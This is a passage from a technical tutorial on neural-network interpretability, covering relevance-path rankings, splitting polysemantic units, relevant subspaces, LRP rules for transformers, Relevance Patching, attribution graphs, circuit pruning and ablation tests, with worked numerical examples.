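A more serious limit for path rankings is that Dreyer and colleagues clustered attributions to only one lower layer. If two concepts reach the unit through the same lower units and separate only further down, PURE will put them in the same cluster. Clustering longer paths might solve this, and Dreyer and colleagues suggest testing whole circuits.

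Rankings within a cluster should also be scored on new images, because the method groups the original images by their path scores and we expect those scores to look consistent within each group.

### Splitting the channel itself

PURE leaves the network unchanged, so its virtual units cannot be ablated or placed in a condition set. Hesse and colleagues make both operations possible by replacing a polysemantic channel with separate channels.

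One test for polysemantic channels starts with channels that matter to more than one class. A channel matters to a class if it supplies more than 3 percent of the layer's attribution in over 75 percent of the class's training images. Such a channel might still detect a single shared feature, such as one common to two breeds of dog, so the test also compares each class's average attributions to the layer below. If the cosine similarity between the two averages is under 0.5, the channel counts as polysemantic. Channel 1660 of a ResNet-50 matters to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", with a similarity of 0.47, just under the threshold.

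They then insert a copy of the layer in which three channels replace the original one:

- The first keeps the incoming weights except those from lower channels that mainly serve the second concept.
- The second keeps the incoming weights except those that mainly serve the first concept.
- The third keeps only the weights that serve neither concept in particular.

Adding the first two channels and subtracting the third restores the original channel, because every weight then counts once. For the unit that responds to fur and mazes, the first channel receives input from p and r, the second from q and r, and the third from r. On a fur image, their values are 7, 3 and 3, so the restored activation is 7 + 3 − 3 = 7, the same as the original.

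Hesse and colleagues applied this to every channel in the last convolutional layer that met their criteria. On validation images of the first concept, the matching new channel reached 114 percent of the original activation on average, and the other new channel −9 percent. On images of the second concept, the averages were 125 percent for the matching channel and −21 percent for the other. The third channel stayed close to zero, so the two concepts shared few important inputs.

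These numbers are encouraging, but the procedure cuts connections according to the classes they serve, so some separation between those classes is expected. When Hesse and colleagues generated an image to activate the new "digital clock" channel strongly, faint cauliflower patterns were still visible. The method also needs class labels, separates only two concepts at a time and uses hand-chosen thresholds. It cannot separate two concepts that always appear in the same class.

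*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. It scales the contributions zᵢⱼ to a unit so that only their proportions matter, then clusters them with an algorithm that also determines the number of clusters. Each incoming weight then goes to the subunits whose clusters use it most, or is divided equally if no cluster clearly uses it most. In the fur-and-maze example, p's weight would go to one subunit, q's to the other, and each would get half of r's. On a fur image, the subunits would have values of 5.5 and 1.5, which again add up to 7.

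The main test used DINOv2, this time as the network to be explained. The similarity score for a unit's top images rose from 36 to 65 out of 100, while classification accuracy stayed at 84.3 percent. Alternatives that learn a new set of features, including sparse autoencoders, lost up to 7 percentage points of accuracy. Splitting the weights at random worked much less well, so the gain did not come just from having more units.

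Bağcı and colleagues also built features by clustering raw activations. These features scored higher on image similarity, but DUNE did better when vision-language models judged the images and on tests of how well a single concept predicted a unit's activation. These results partly support using attributions, although the alternatives also differed in how they built and decoded their features.

Estimates of how common polysemantic units are depend heavily on the method. In one configuration, DUNE split 673 of the layer's 768 units, a much larger share than PURE's few hundred out of 2,048. The networks also differ, and a split does not prove that a unit had two unrelated meanings. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) found that later layers of a ResNet-50 scored as more polysemantic than earlier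 ones. But their index gives higher scores when clusters match labelled categories, which may raise the scores of later layers.

DUNE treats every unit separately, so several units can end up with subunits for the same concept. Splitting units therefore does not bring together a concept spread across a layer.

### Relevance along a direction

We can represent a concept shared by several channels as a direction, which is a weighted combination of channels, or as a subspace spanned by several directions. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) adds a virtual layer that converts the activations into coordinates along new directions and immediately converts them back. The directions form an orthogonal matrix U, so they all have length 1 and meet at right angles. Because UUᵀ is the identity matrix, the two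 conversions cancel and the network's output doesn't change.

Let a be the list of activations and let Uₖ contain the directions that span subspace k. The coordinates in that subspace are Uₖᵀa, and its relevance under the basic rule is

Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa)ᵀ(Uₖᵀg), where gⱼ = Rⱼ / aⱼ

The vector g, which Chormai and colleagues call the context vector, describes how strongly the target responds to each activation. Relevance is conserved, because

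Σₖ Rₖ = aᵀUUᵀg = aᵀg = Σⱼ Rⱼ

To make a heatmap for one subspace, we mask the other subspaces in the virtual layer and continue propagating relevance down to the input, just as concept relevance propagation does with channels.

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the subspace with the highest average relevance for a class:

maximise E[(Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀg)] subject to UᵀU = I

Here U contains only the directions of the subspace we want, and E is the average over images. The solution consists of the eigenvectors of E[agᵀ + gaᵀ] with the largest eigenvalues, so it requires no iterative training. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) ignores g and can select a direction in which the activations vary a lot without affecting the score.

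In the small network, the activations of c and d are (4, 4) and the context vector for "dog" is (1, 0.5). For this one input, the most relevant direction is about 0.81·c + 0.58·d. Its relevance is 6.16, slightly more than the dog score of 6. The perpendicular direction has a relevance of −0.16.

Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA on 50 ImageNet classes by removing image patches, starting with the most relevant. A lower test score means the class score fell faster. The table gives the results with LRP for one version of VGG-16 and for NFNet-F0, a newer classifier.

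| What the heatmap uses | VGG-16 | NFNet-F0 |
|---|---|---|
| One random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 |
| First PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 4.55 |
| First PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 |
| The whole layer | 5.97 | 3.75 |

The best direction did much better than the best channel, which is good reason to think these networks spread the evidence for a class over many channels. On VGG-16, it also did better than the whole layer. Chormai and colleagues attribute this to inhibitory signals that hide mildly relevant features in the full heatmap. The −0.16 in the small network is one such signal. But a direction that carries most of the evidence for "dog" may combine fur, ears and a lawn, so it does not necessarily correspond to a concept.

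Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) therefore looks for several subspaces at once. It sets negative relevances to zero and maximises two nested averages:

maximise M⁰·⁵ₖ M²ₙ [max(0, Rₖₙ)] subject to UᵀU = I

Rₖₙ is the relevance of subspace k for image n, and Mᵖ raises values to the power p, averages them and takes the p-th root. The inner average is higher for subspaces that are highly relevant to some images. A subspace with relevances of 8 and 0 on two images scores 5.66, while one with 4 and 4 scores 4. The outer average is higher when the values are balanced across subspaces, so 4 and 4 give 4, but 8 and 0 give 2. The optimisation starts from random directions and improves them step by step, but it may not find the best solution.

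For "basketball", four subspaces in VGG-16 picked out the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball. In a version of the patch test that removes patches for all four subspaces in parallel, DRSA scored 2.81 on VGG-16, compared with 4.07 for random subspaces and 3.20 for DRSA without the context vector. On NFNet-F0, DRSA scored 1.96 with or without the context vector. The test rewards subspaces that highlight different parts of an image, so it provides little evidence about concepts that occupy the same place, such as colour and texture.

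VGG-16 partly relies on Chinese watermarks to recognise cartons, and one of the four DRSA subspaces captured them. When Chormai and colleagues added watermarks to a quarter of the non-carton images, accuracy fell from about 82 to 76 percent. Subtracting the watermark subspace's excess relevance from the carton score recovered 3.6 points, compared with 4.8 points for retraining the last layer on images with added watermarks. They subtracted only the excess because the subspace also contained some evidence unrelated to watermarks.

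Each of these subspaces has 128 dimensions, a quarter of the 512 channels. A large subspace, like a channel with many positions, can mix relevance from different routes, so multiplying its average fractions along a path may give the wrong score. Using a single direction at a single position avoids this problem.

### Changing the basis changes the ranking

The directions used to describe a layer form its basis. In the small network, we can replace c and d with two new coordinates:

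- s = 0.6·c + 0.8·d = 5.6
- t = 0.8·c − 0.6·d = 0.8

These directions are perpendicular and have length 1. We can recover c as 0.6·s + 0.8·t and d as 0.8·s − 0.6·t, so the network computes exactly the same function for every input. The dog score is now s + 0.5·t, which is still 6. However, the paths from the lower units to "dog" have different relevances:

| From | Through c | Through d | Through s | Through t | Total in either basis |
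|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| a2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| a3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If fur corresponds to c, a2 ranks above a3, and a3 suppresses fur. If fur corresponds to s, a3 ranks above a2 and activates fur. The lower units' total relevance is the same in both cases, because the basic rule depends only on the function that connects them to the dog score. A change of basis further up may therefore invalidate claims about a unit's paths, but not claims about its total relevance.

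Setting a3 to zero raises c from 4 to 5 and lowers s from 5.6 to 4.6, which is consistent with both rankings. Each ranking is correct for its own target, so ablation cannot help us choose between them. To decide whether c or s should be called "fur", we need to compare how they respond across many images with and without fur.

The problem remains when an algorithm chooses the basis. For "cat", the most relevant PRCA direction is about 0.49·c + 0.87·d. The units a1, a2 and a3 contribute 3.71, 0.49 and 1.25 to this direction, and 4.41, 0.81 and 0.36 to the "dog" direction. So the order of a2 and a3 depends on which class we used to find the direction.

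One reason to prefer the original channels is that the ReLU acts on each of them separately and would compute something different in another basis. But the next layer computes weighted combinations of channels, and the results for PRCA suggest that these combinations often matter more than any single channel.

A new basis also affects which propagation rules we can use. Coordinates such as t can be negative even when every channel is positive. Here a3 contributes −2 to t's total of 0.8, a fraction of −2.5. The threshold search for paths relies on fractions between 0 and 1, so it can now miss strong paths.

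## Relevance paths in transformers and language models

The basic LRP rule divides relevance among contributions of the form aᵢwᵢⱼ, where the weight wᵢⱼ is fixed. The transformers used in current language models also multiply activations by other activations and rescale whole vectors, and the basic rule covers neither operation. Tracing a concept through a language model with path scores therefore requires extra rules.

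### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. This vector is called the residual stream because every layer adds something to it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention block has several heads. Each head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one by taking a weighted average of vectors called values. To get the weights, it multiplies a query from the current token by a key from each earlier token, then applies a softmax to the results. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time and contains a hidden layer of neurons. A normalisation step rescales the stream before each block reads it. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

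Since the blocks only add to the residual stream, a neuron in layer 3 can affect a neuron in layer 20 directly or through any of the 16 layers in between. If each of those layers can be used or skipped, there are 65,536 combinations, not counting the choice of heads or neurons within each layer. A condition set for a single path must therefore specify which blocks the relevance skips as well as which units it passes through.

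### Rules for products and normalisation

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identified attention heads and LayerNorm, a common form of normalisation, as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable.

If a unit multiplies a gate of 2 by a signal of 3 to get 6, gradient times input assigns 6 to the gate and 6 to the signal, so the total relevance doubles from 6 to 12. Many recent models have such a gate in every MLP block, and a path through ten of them would end up with 1,024 times its proper score.

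Normalisation has the opposite effect and removes almost all the relevance. RMSNorm, a simple version, divides a vector by its root mean square, which is 5 for the vector (1, 7), so the second output is 7/5 = 1.4. Multiplying the whole vector by any positive number would leave this output unchanged, so the two gradient-times-input values must sum to zero. They are −0.028 and 0.028.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, collect the usual remedies. Most of them treat part of the operation as a constant during the backward pass:

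| Operation | Remedy | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the denominator constant | 7/5 passes all 1.4 to the second input |
| Activation function | Identity rule: pass all relevance to the single input | – |
| Multiplicative gate | Half rule: give half to each factor | 3 to the gate and 3 to the signal |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant | – |

The identity rule matters because transformers often use smooth activation functions such as SiLU instead of ReLU. SiLU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. At an input of about −1.28, the output is −0.28 but the slope is zero, so a gradient would pass nothing back. The identity rule avoids this by treating the factor, which is 0.22 at that input, as a constant. This factor is the same ratio f(z)/z that Ancona and colleagues found in the epsilon rule.

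With these rules and the basic rule for linear layers, LRP again becomes activation times gradient, but in a partly frozen copy of the model with the same forward pass. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the frozen attention and normalisation steps conserve relevance, and that gated MLP blocks conserve it only with the half rule.

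Early versions of LRP for transformers left out the MLP blocks, according to Arras and colleagues, so they could not have scored a path through an MLP neuron. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which is intended to work on new architectures without being adapted to each one. It runs backwards through the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software already records for computing gradients.

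### What constant attention leaves unexplained

If we hold the attention weights constant, we can trace what a head copied, but we cannot explain why it attended to that token. This matters for a standard test sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) summarises the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found for this task in GPT-2, in which name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output and S-inhibition heads suppress the subject, "John".

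The S-inhibition heads do this mainly by changing the queries of the name movers, which makes the name movers attend less to "John". If attention weights are treated as constants, no relevance flows back through the queries. A ranking would then include the path from "Mary" through a name mover but omit the S-inhibition heads that made the name mover attend to "Mary".

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that stopping relevance at the softmax avoids the problem instead of solving it. Their method, AttnLRP, divides the relevance of an attention output equally between the values and the attention weights, then sends the second half back through the softmax:

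Rᵢ = xᵢ (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

Here xᵢ is the attention score for token i, sᵢ is the resulting weight, and R′ is the relevance that arrives at the weights. Suppose a head has scores of 1.10 and 0 for two tokens, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 4 and 0, the output is 3. Treating the attention weights as constant assigns all 3 units of relevance to the first value. AttnLRP assigns 1.5 to that value and 1.5 to its attention weight. Of the weight's share, 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) = 0.41 reaches the score and can continue to the query and key. If both values were 4, neither score would receive any relevance, which makes sense because moving attention between the tokens would not change the output.

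In the first case, 1.09 of the 1.5 is missing. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to a hidden bias, because a softmax gives every token equal weight even when all its inputs are zero. They argue that earlier rules, which forced full conservation here, often became numerically unstable.

The example also shows two weaknesses of the formula. First, the division of relevance between tokens depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. Subtracting 1.10 from both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the second token's score then receives the 0.41 and the first receives nothing. Second, the formula assigns almost no relevance to the scores when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. If the first score were 6.91, giving a weight of 0.999, it would receive only about 0.014, although setting it to zero would halve the output.

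AttnLRP still gives information that treating attention as constant cannot, and it takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues report that it outperformed other attribution methods on models including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral 8x7b. They also used it to find neurons that matter to a prediction. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", the model's output was "Arctic", and one relevant neuron responded most strongly to words about cold and winter. Disabling that neuron and activating one for dry climates changed the output to "Desert". This change confirms that the neurons affect the output, but it does not test the paths into them.

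### Attribution patching and Relevance Patching

Activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input, can find the components a model uses for a task, but it needs a forward pass for every component. In a 12-layer model with a 15-token prompt, testing the residual stream, attention output and MLP output at every layer and token takes 540 passes for one pair of prompts.

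Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects at once:

estimated effect of n = (n_patch − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

Here n is a component's activation vector, L is the metric, and the gradient comes from the original prompt. The results are averaged over pairs of prompts. In the small network, the patch lowered a1 from 2 to 0.5, and the gradient of the dog score with respect to a1 is 2.5. The estimate is −1.5 × 2.5 = −3.75, which exactly matches the drop from 6 to 2.25 that patching produced.

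Relevance Patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient ρ:

estimated effect of n = (n_patch − n_original) · ρ

The coefficient ρᵢ is a unit's relevance divided by its activation, so Rᵢ = aᵢρᵢ. Under the basic rule in a ReLU network, ρᵢ equals the gradient and the two methods agree. In a transformer, the special rules make them differ. Both methods need two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass.

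In the normalisation example, suppose a patch changes the vector from (1, 7) to (1, −7). The second output falls from 1.4 to −1.4, a change of −2.8. The gradient there is only 0.004, so attribution patching predicts −14 × 0.004 = −0.056. RelP keeps the denominator at 5 and predicts −14/5 = −2.8, which is exactly right because the patch changes the vector's direction but not its size. If the patch had doubled the 7 to 14, the output would have risen by only 0.01, and RelP's estimate of 1.4 would have been far worse than the gradient's 0.03. RelP should work best when the two prompts are similar except in the detail under study.

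### The indirect-object test

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John, with the two names swapped in the second prompt of each pair. The metric was the difference between the two names' logits. They compared the estimates from attribution patching and RelP with the results of activation patching in eight models. The table gives the correlations, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

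| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551, 0.993 | 0.961, 0.982 | 0.671, 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507, 0.967 | 0.981, 0.986 | 0.728, 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717, 0.981 | 0.933, 0.965 | 0.684, 0.922 |
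| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.006, while RelP reached 0.956. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, the improvement must come from the rules for normalisation and activation functions alone, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the basic rule for linear layers and these models have no gates. This fits Nanda's explanation that attribution patching fails in the residual stream largely because of LayerNorm.

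For attention outputs, the gain was usually small, and RelP did slightly worse in GPT-2 Small. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list a rule that holds attention weights constant, but the experiments did not use it, so the results are not evidence for or against it. The correlations are much lower for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. The highest, 0.622, accounts for only about 39 percent of the variation. One model is not enough to establish a trend, but I would not assume that the GPT-2 results carry over to today's much larger models.

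The metric makes RelP contrastive. The difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" is the same kind of seed as "dog" minus "cat", so evidence that raises both names equally cancels out. RelP also subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's. If a head only signals that the second name in the sentence appears again, its activation may be nearly the same in both prompts, and it will score close to zero even if the model depends on it. Activation patching also misses such heads on these pairs, so a high correlation between the two methods does not rule out this error.

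### From components to paths

Each score in the table is for a whole component at a particular token, and it combines all the routes from that component to the output, as a unit's relevance did in the image classifiers. To rank paths, we also need scores for the connections.

Arora and colleagues extend RelP to individual MLP neurons and the edges between them. For a source neuron s and a target neuron t, the edge score is the activation of s times the gradient of t with respect to s in the frozen model. This is relevance from an activation seed at t. To express how much of the output passes along the edge, they calculate

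flow(s → t) = (edge score / activation of t) × relevance of t

which is the relevance message from t to s. The edge score itself is the one to use when the question is what activates t.

The gradient from t to s includes every route through the neurons between them. Suppose s contributes 2 to t directly and 1 through a neuron m. The total is 3, and a ranking that listed both this total and the path s–m–t would count the 1 twice. Arora and colleagues therefore also block gradients through the intermediate MLP blocks, which leaves only the direct contribution of 2. The edge still includes routes through attention heads, with the attention weights frozen.

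They tested both versions on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They started from the roughly 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, kept the strongest edges between them and set the other edges to average values. The direct version did best, recovering over 80 percent of the model's performance with about 100,000 edges. This is good evidence that the direct scores identify useful edges, though a list of 100,000 is too long for anyone to read.

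The results were less favourable to RelP on a separate benchmark that scores connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Its average error across five tasks was 0.08, the same as that of ordinary attribution patching with replacement activations from another prompt. The better propagation rules seem to matter more for some tasks and levels of detail than for others.

### Sparse autoencoder features as targets

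Neurons in language models can be polysemantic, like the channels of image classifiers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to solve this by learning to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature's activation is usually a weighted sum of the original activations followed by a ReLU or a similar function, so it can serve as a seed just as channel c can. People can also use LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, to find inputs that help them label such features.

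To score the paths between features, we place an SAE at each of two layers. Suppose a feature in the upper layer has an activation of 4, and two active features in the lower layer contribute 2 and 1.2. The remaining 0.8 comes from the error term, which is the part of the lower layer's activations that the SAE did not reconstruct. Relevance is conserved only if the error term is assigned this 0.8, but a path that ends there cannot be interpreted.

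The share of a model's activations that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave unexplained can be large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used 26 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, one for each layer, with 425,984 features in all. On the prompts it tested, the unexplained variance ranged from 6 percent in the first layer to 53 percent in a late one. An SAE that misses half the variance could easily miss important paths too, although variance is not a measure of relevance. Between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example had nonzero scores, so even a sparse basis leaves many candidates.

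Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP with SAE features on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The prompts put words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", and the metric compared the two forms of the verb. They used 300 examples to find the circuits and 100 others to evaluate them. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance a circuit keeps when everything else has average activations:

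(circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Faithfulness is the fraction of the gap between the fully ablated model and the full model that a circuit recovers. If the metric is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. About 100 SAE features accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. RelP matched the faithfulness of integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several intermediate activations and needed ten steps here. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely damaged performance, so the readable features alone were not enough for the task.

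Arora and colleagues question whether neurons are much worse than SAE features as units for circuits. They point out that earlier comparisons used the outputs of MLP blocks, where a linear layer has already mixed the neurons. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to perfect faithfulness, similar to circuits of SAE features. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so neurons can be considered a natural basis for the same reason as the ReLU channels of an image classifier. The small size of these circuits doesn't show whether a person can say what each neuron represents.

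### Attribution graphs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, another way to trace connections between features. They replaced the MLP blocks with cross-layer transcoders, which learn to reproduce what the blocks compute using sparse features. For a given prompt, they also froze the remaining nonlinear operations so that each feature affects later ones linearly.

Scoring an edge in an attribution graph is very close to LRP. In a linear system, LRP's basic rule gives each source a score equal to its activation times its total weight into the target. If both methods used the same features and froze the same operations, their direct edge scores would agree. The main difference is that relevance between SAE features still passes through the model's own MLP neurons, whereas paths in an attribution graph pass through transcoders, and the graph needs error terms for whatever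 the transcoders get wrong.

Arora and colleagues repeated one of Anthropic's examples with ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". They kept neurons whose relevance was at least 0.5 percent of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens, after manually excluding 12 neurons. From the remaining 257, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic's graph, from a different model, has the same six categories.

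They then multiplied the activations of each group by a chosen factor. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, and the "state" group was the only one that did not change the top answer. On a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is good evidence that the model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step. The six-part diagram is less certain because it leaves out 234 of the high-scoring neurons, and people chose the rest partly by their descriptions.

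It is also unclear how much the transcoders add. According to Arora and colleagues, Anthropic did not report results for the same gradient-based tracing with neurons in place of transcoder features. The seed, a sum of the five highest logits, also differs from the one RelP uses in the indirect-object test. It is not contrastive, so it includes neurons that support several likely answers at once.

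### Pruning a model down to a circuit

We can also delete whatever has little relevance and see whether the model still does the task, instead of drawing a graph. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) score neurons, attention heads and individual weights with LRP, average the scores over a set of examples and remove the lowest-scoring ones first.

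In tests on six sets of 128 sentences, LRP found smaller circuits of weights for the indirect-object task in OPT-125M, a small language model, than gradients, neuron activations or Wanda did. Wanda, a pruning method based on the size of weights and activations, was slightly better for general compression. Removing half the weights from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 5.48 to 6.94 with Wanda and to 7.14 with LRP. So LRP seems more useful for finding the weights a particular task needs than for general compression.

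A circuit of weights applies to every input, which makes it easier to reuse than a graph built for one prompt. But the model uses the same weights at every token, so such a circuit cannot distinguish a path that starts at "Mary" from one that starts at "John".

Hatefi and colleagues also subtract each component's relevance for an unwanted behaviour from its relevance for ordinary text, and prune the components with the lowest scores. This contrasts two sets of inputs rather than two outputs. A neuron with 0.1 for ordinary text and 0.5 for toxic text scores −0.4, so it is pruned before a neuron with 0.6 for ordinary text and 0.7 for toxic text, which scores −0.1. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3 percent of those in the layers they pruned, made OPT's responses clearly less toxic on average without raising perplexity. However, the prompt-by-prompt results come from the same 93 prompts they used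 to choose the neurons, so the effect on new prompts could be smaller.

Pruning can also remove parts that a circuit needs. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found that attribution patching discards S-inhibition heads when the circuit must be very small. They used attribution patching only for a first selection, then applied edge pruning, a slower and more faithful method, to what was left. This kept the S-inhibition heads and was 46 percent faster than the baseline algorithms.

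*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) raises more serious doubts about attribution in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer token is the obvious seed, but it saturated in every such model the paper tested, presumably because the written reasoning had already made the answer almost certain. Pruning with this seed destroyed reasoning accuracy while perplexity hardly changed, so the stable perplexity in the toxicity experiment is weak evidence that OPT kept its other abilities.

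The same work could not localise causal importance to groups smaller than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancelled out. Path scores revealed a similar cancellation in unit a3 of the small network. It is not known whether path scores would also help in a reasoning model, because effects there cancel between neurons as well as between the routes from one neuron.

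## Testing whether highly ranked paths matter

A path near the top of a ranking suggests three different claims:

- The path carried a lot of relevance on this input, under the chosen propagation rule.
- Removing the path would lower the concept's activation.
- Keeping only this path would preserve the activation.

A path's score measures only how much relevance the path carried. Claims about removing or keeping a path are predictions about how a changed network would behave, and only an experiment can test them.

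### Deletion, insertion and path patching

To make a deletion curve, we remove the paths in ranked order, starting with the highest score, and record the concept's activation after each step. If the ranking is good, the activation falls quickly. Achtibat and colleagues did much the same for class scores when they zeroed the watermark filters. An insertion curve tests whether a few paths are enough to activate the concept. It starts with every candidate path removed and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking makes the activation rise quickly.

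Removing almost any part of a network does some damage, so both curves should be compared with curves for paths taken in random order. In the small network, c has an activation of 4, and the connections from a1, a2 and a3 carry relevances of 4, 1 and −1. The table shows c's activation after each step. The random columns average over all six orders.

| Connections removed or restored | Removing, ranked | Removing, random | Restoring, ranked | Restoring, random |
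|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.67 | 4 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.67 | 5 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The ranked order does better than the random orders in both tests. The insertion curve rises to 5, above the original activation, because the suppressor a3 comes last.

Random paths can be too weak a control in a large network. A long path picked at random from VGG-16 will usually pass through an inactive unit, so removing it changes little or nothing. Sampling only active paths that cover the same layers gives a fairer control. A comparison with paths that rank highly for a different concept in the same image is a stricter test. It shows whether the ranking has found routes into the fur channel in particular, or just routes that carry strong signals regardless of the concept.

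Paths share units and connections, which makes it difficult to remove one without damaging others. If we cut the connection from x1 to a1 to remove the path x1–a1–c, we also remove x1–a1–d. Path patching changes only one route. It needs a second input, for which we can again use x1 = 0 and x2 = 1:

1. Recompute a1 with x1 from the second input, which gives 0.5 instead of 2.
2. Pass this value to c only. The concept d still receives the original value of 2.
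3. Record the activation of c, which falls from 4 to 1.

The dog score falls from 6 to 3, a drop equal to the path's score. Patching a1 for both concepts lowered the dog score to 2.25, and the additional drop of 0.75 is the relevance of the path x1–a1–d. RelP's agreement with activation patching in GPT-2 is weaker evidence for path scores than a test like this, because that comparison tested whole components, not individual paths.

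### Why the effects do not add up

Removing a1 lowers c from 4 to 0, which matches a1's relevance of 4. Removing a1 and a2 together also lowers c by only 4, although their relevances sum to 5, because the ReLU stops c at zero. Removing a2 alone lowers c from 4 to 3, an effect that someone could miss by looking only at the deletion curve.

Once the concept's activation has reached zero, the rest of the deletion curve is of little use for judging the order of the remaining paths. Recording the sum before the ReLU helps. In the example, this sum goes from 4 to 0, then to −1, then back to 0, so the steps match the relevances of 4, 1 and −1 exactly. However, this only deals with the ReLU at the target. Longer paths run through other ReLUs, which can switch off in the same way.

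When paths are redundant, removing them one at a time understates their importance. Suppose a max-pooling unit has inputs of 4 and 3.9. Its output is 4, and all the relevance goes to the larger input. Removing that input lowers the output by only 0.1, and removing the smaller one has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 4.

Removing a highly ranked unit can leave a concept's activation unchanged if a backup route becomes active and replaces the unit's contribution. Suppose the activation is p + q, where p = 4 and q = ReLU(4 − 2p). In the original run q is zero, so the activation of 4 comes entirely from p. If we set p to zero, q rises to 4 and the activation stays the same. The relevance of 4 for p correctly describes the original run, but it does not predict the effect of removing p. If we instead cut only the connection from p to the concept, q still receives p = 4 and stays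 at zero, so the activation falls to 0. Patching the path is therefore a better way to measure what one route contributed than removing the unit.

The effect of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Replacing a1 with 1.5, which might be its average over many images, lowers c by only 1, while replacing it with the 0.5 from the second input lowers c by 3. RelP's estimate, the change in activation times the relevance per unit of activation, predicts both drops. The relevance score alone predicts only the effect of setting a unit to zero, so we need to adjust it before comparing it with other ablations.

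Zero is a sensible replacement for a ReLU unit's value because it means the unit detected nothing. For a pixel, zero usually means black, which the network may treat as a feature. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) instead uses patches from a blurred copy in its deletion tests on images. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours.

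### Paths chosen by pruning

A set of paths can preserve a response without having produced it. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) compares two ways of choosing a "pathway", a set of units that connects the input to an output or to a hidden unit. One prunes the network in search of the smallest set of units that keeps the response the same. The other ranks units by their contribution to the response and keeps the highest.

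Pruning can select a backup route. In the example with p and q, an algorithm could delete p and keep q, because the concept's activation would still be 4. It would then label q as critical, although q was inactive when the network processed the input.

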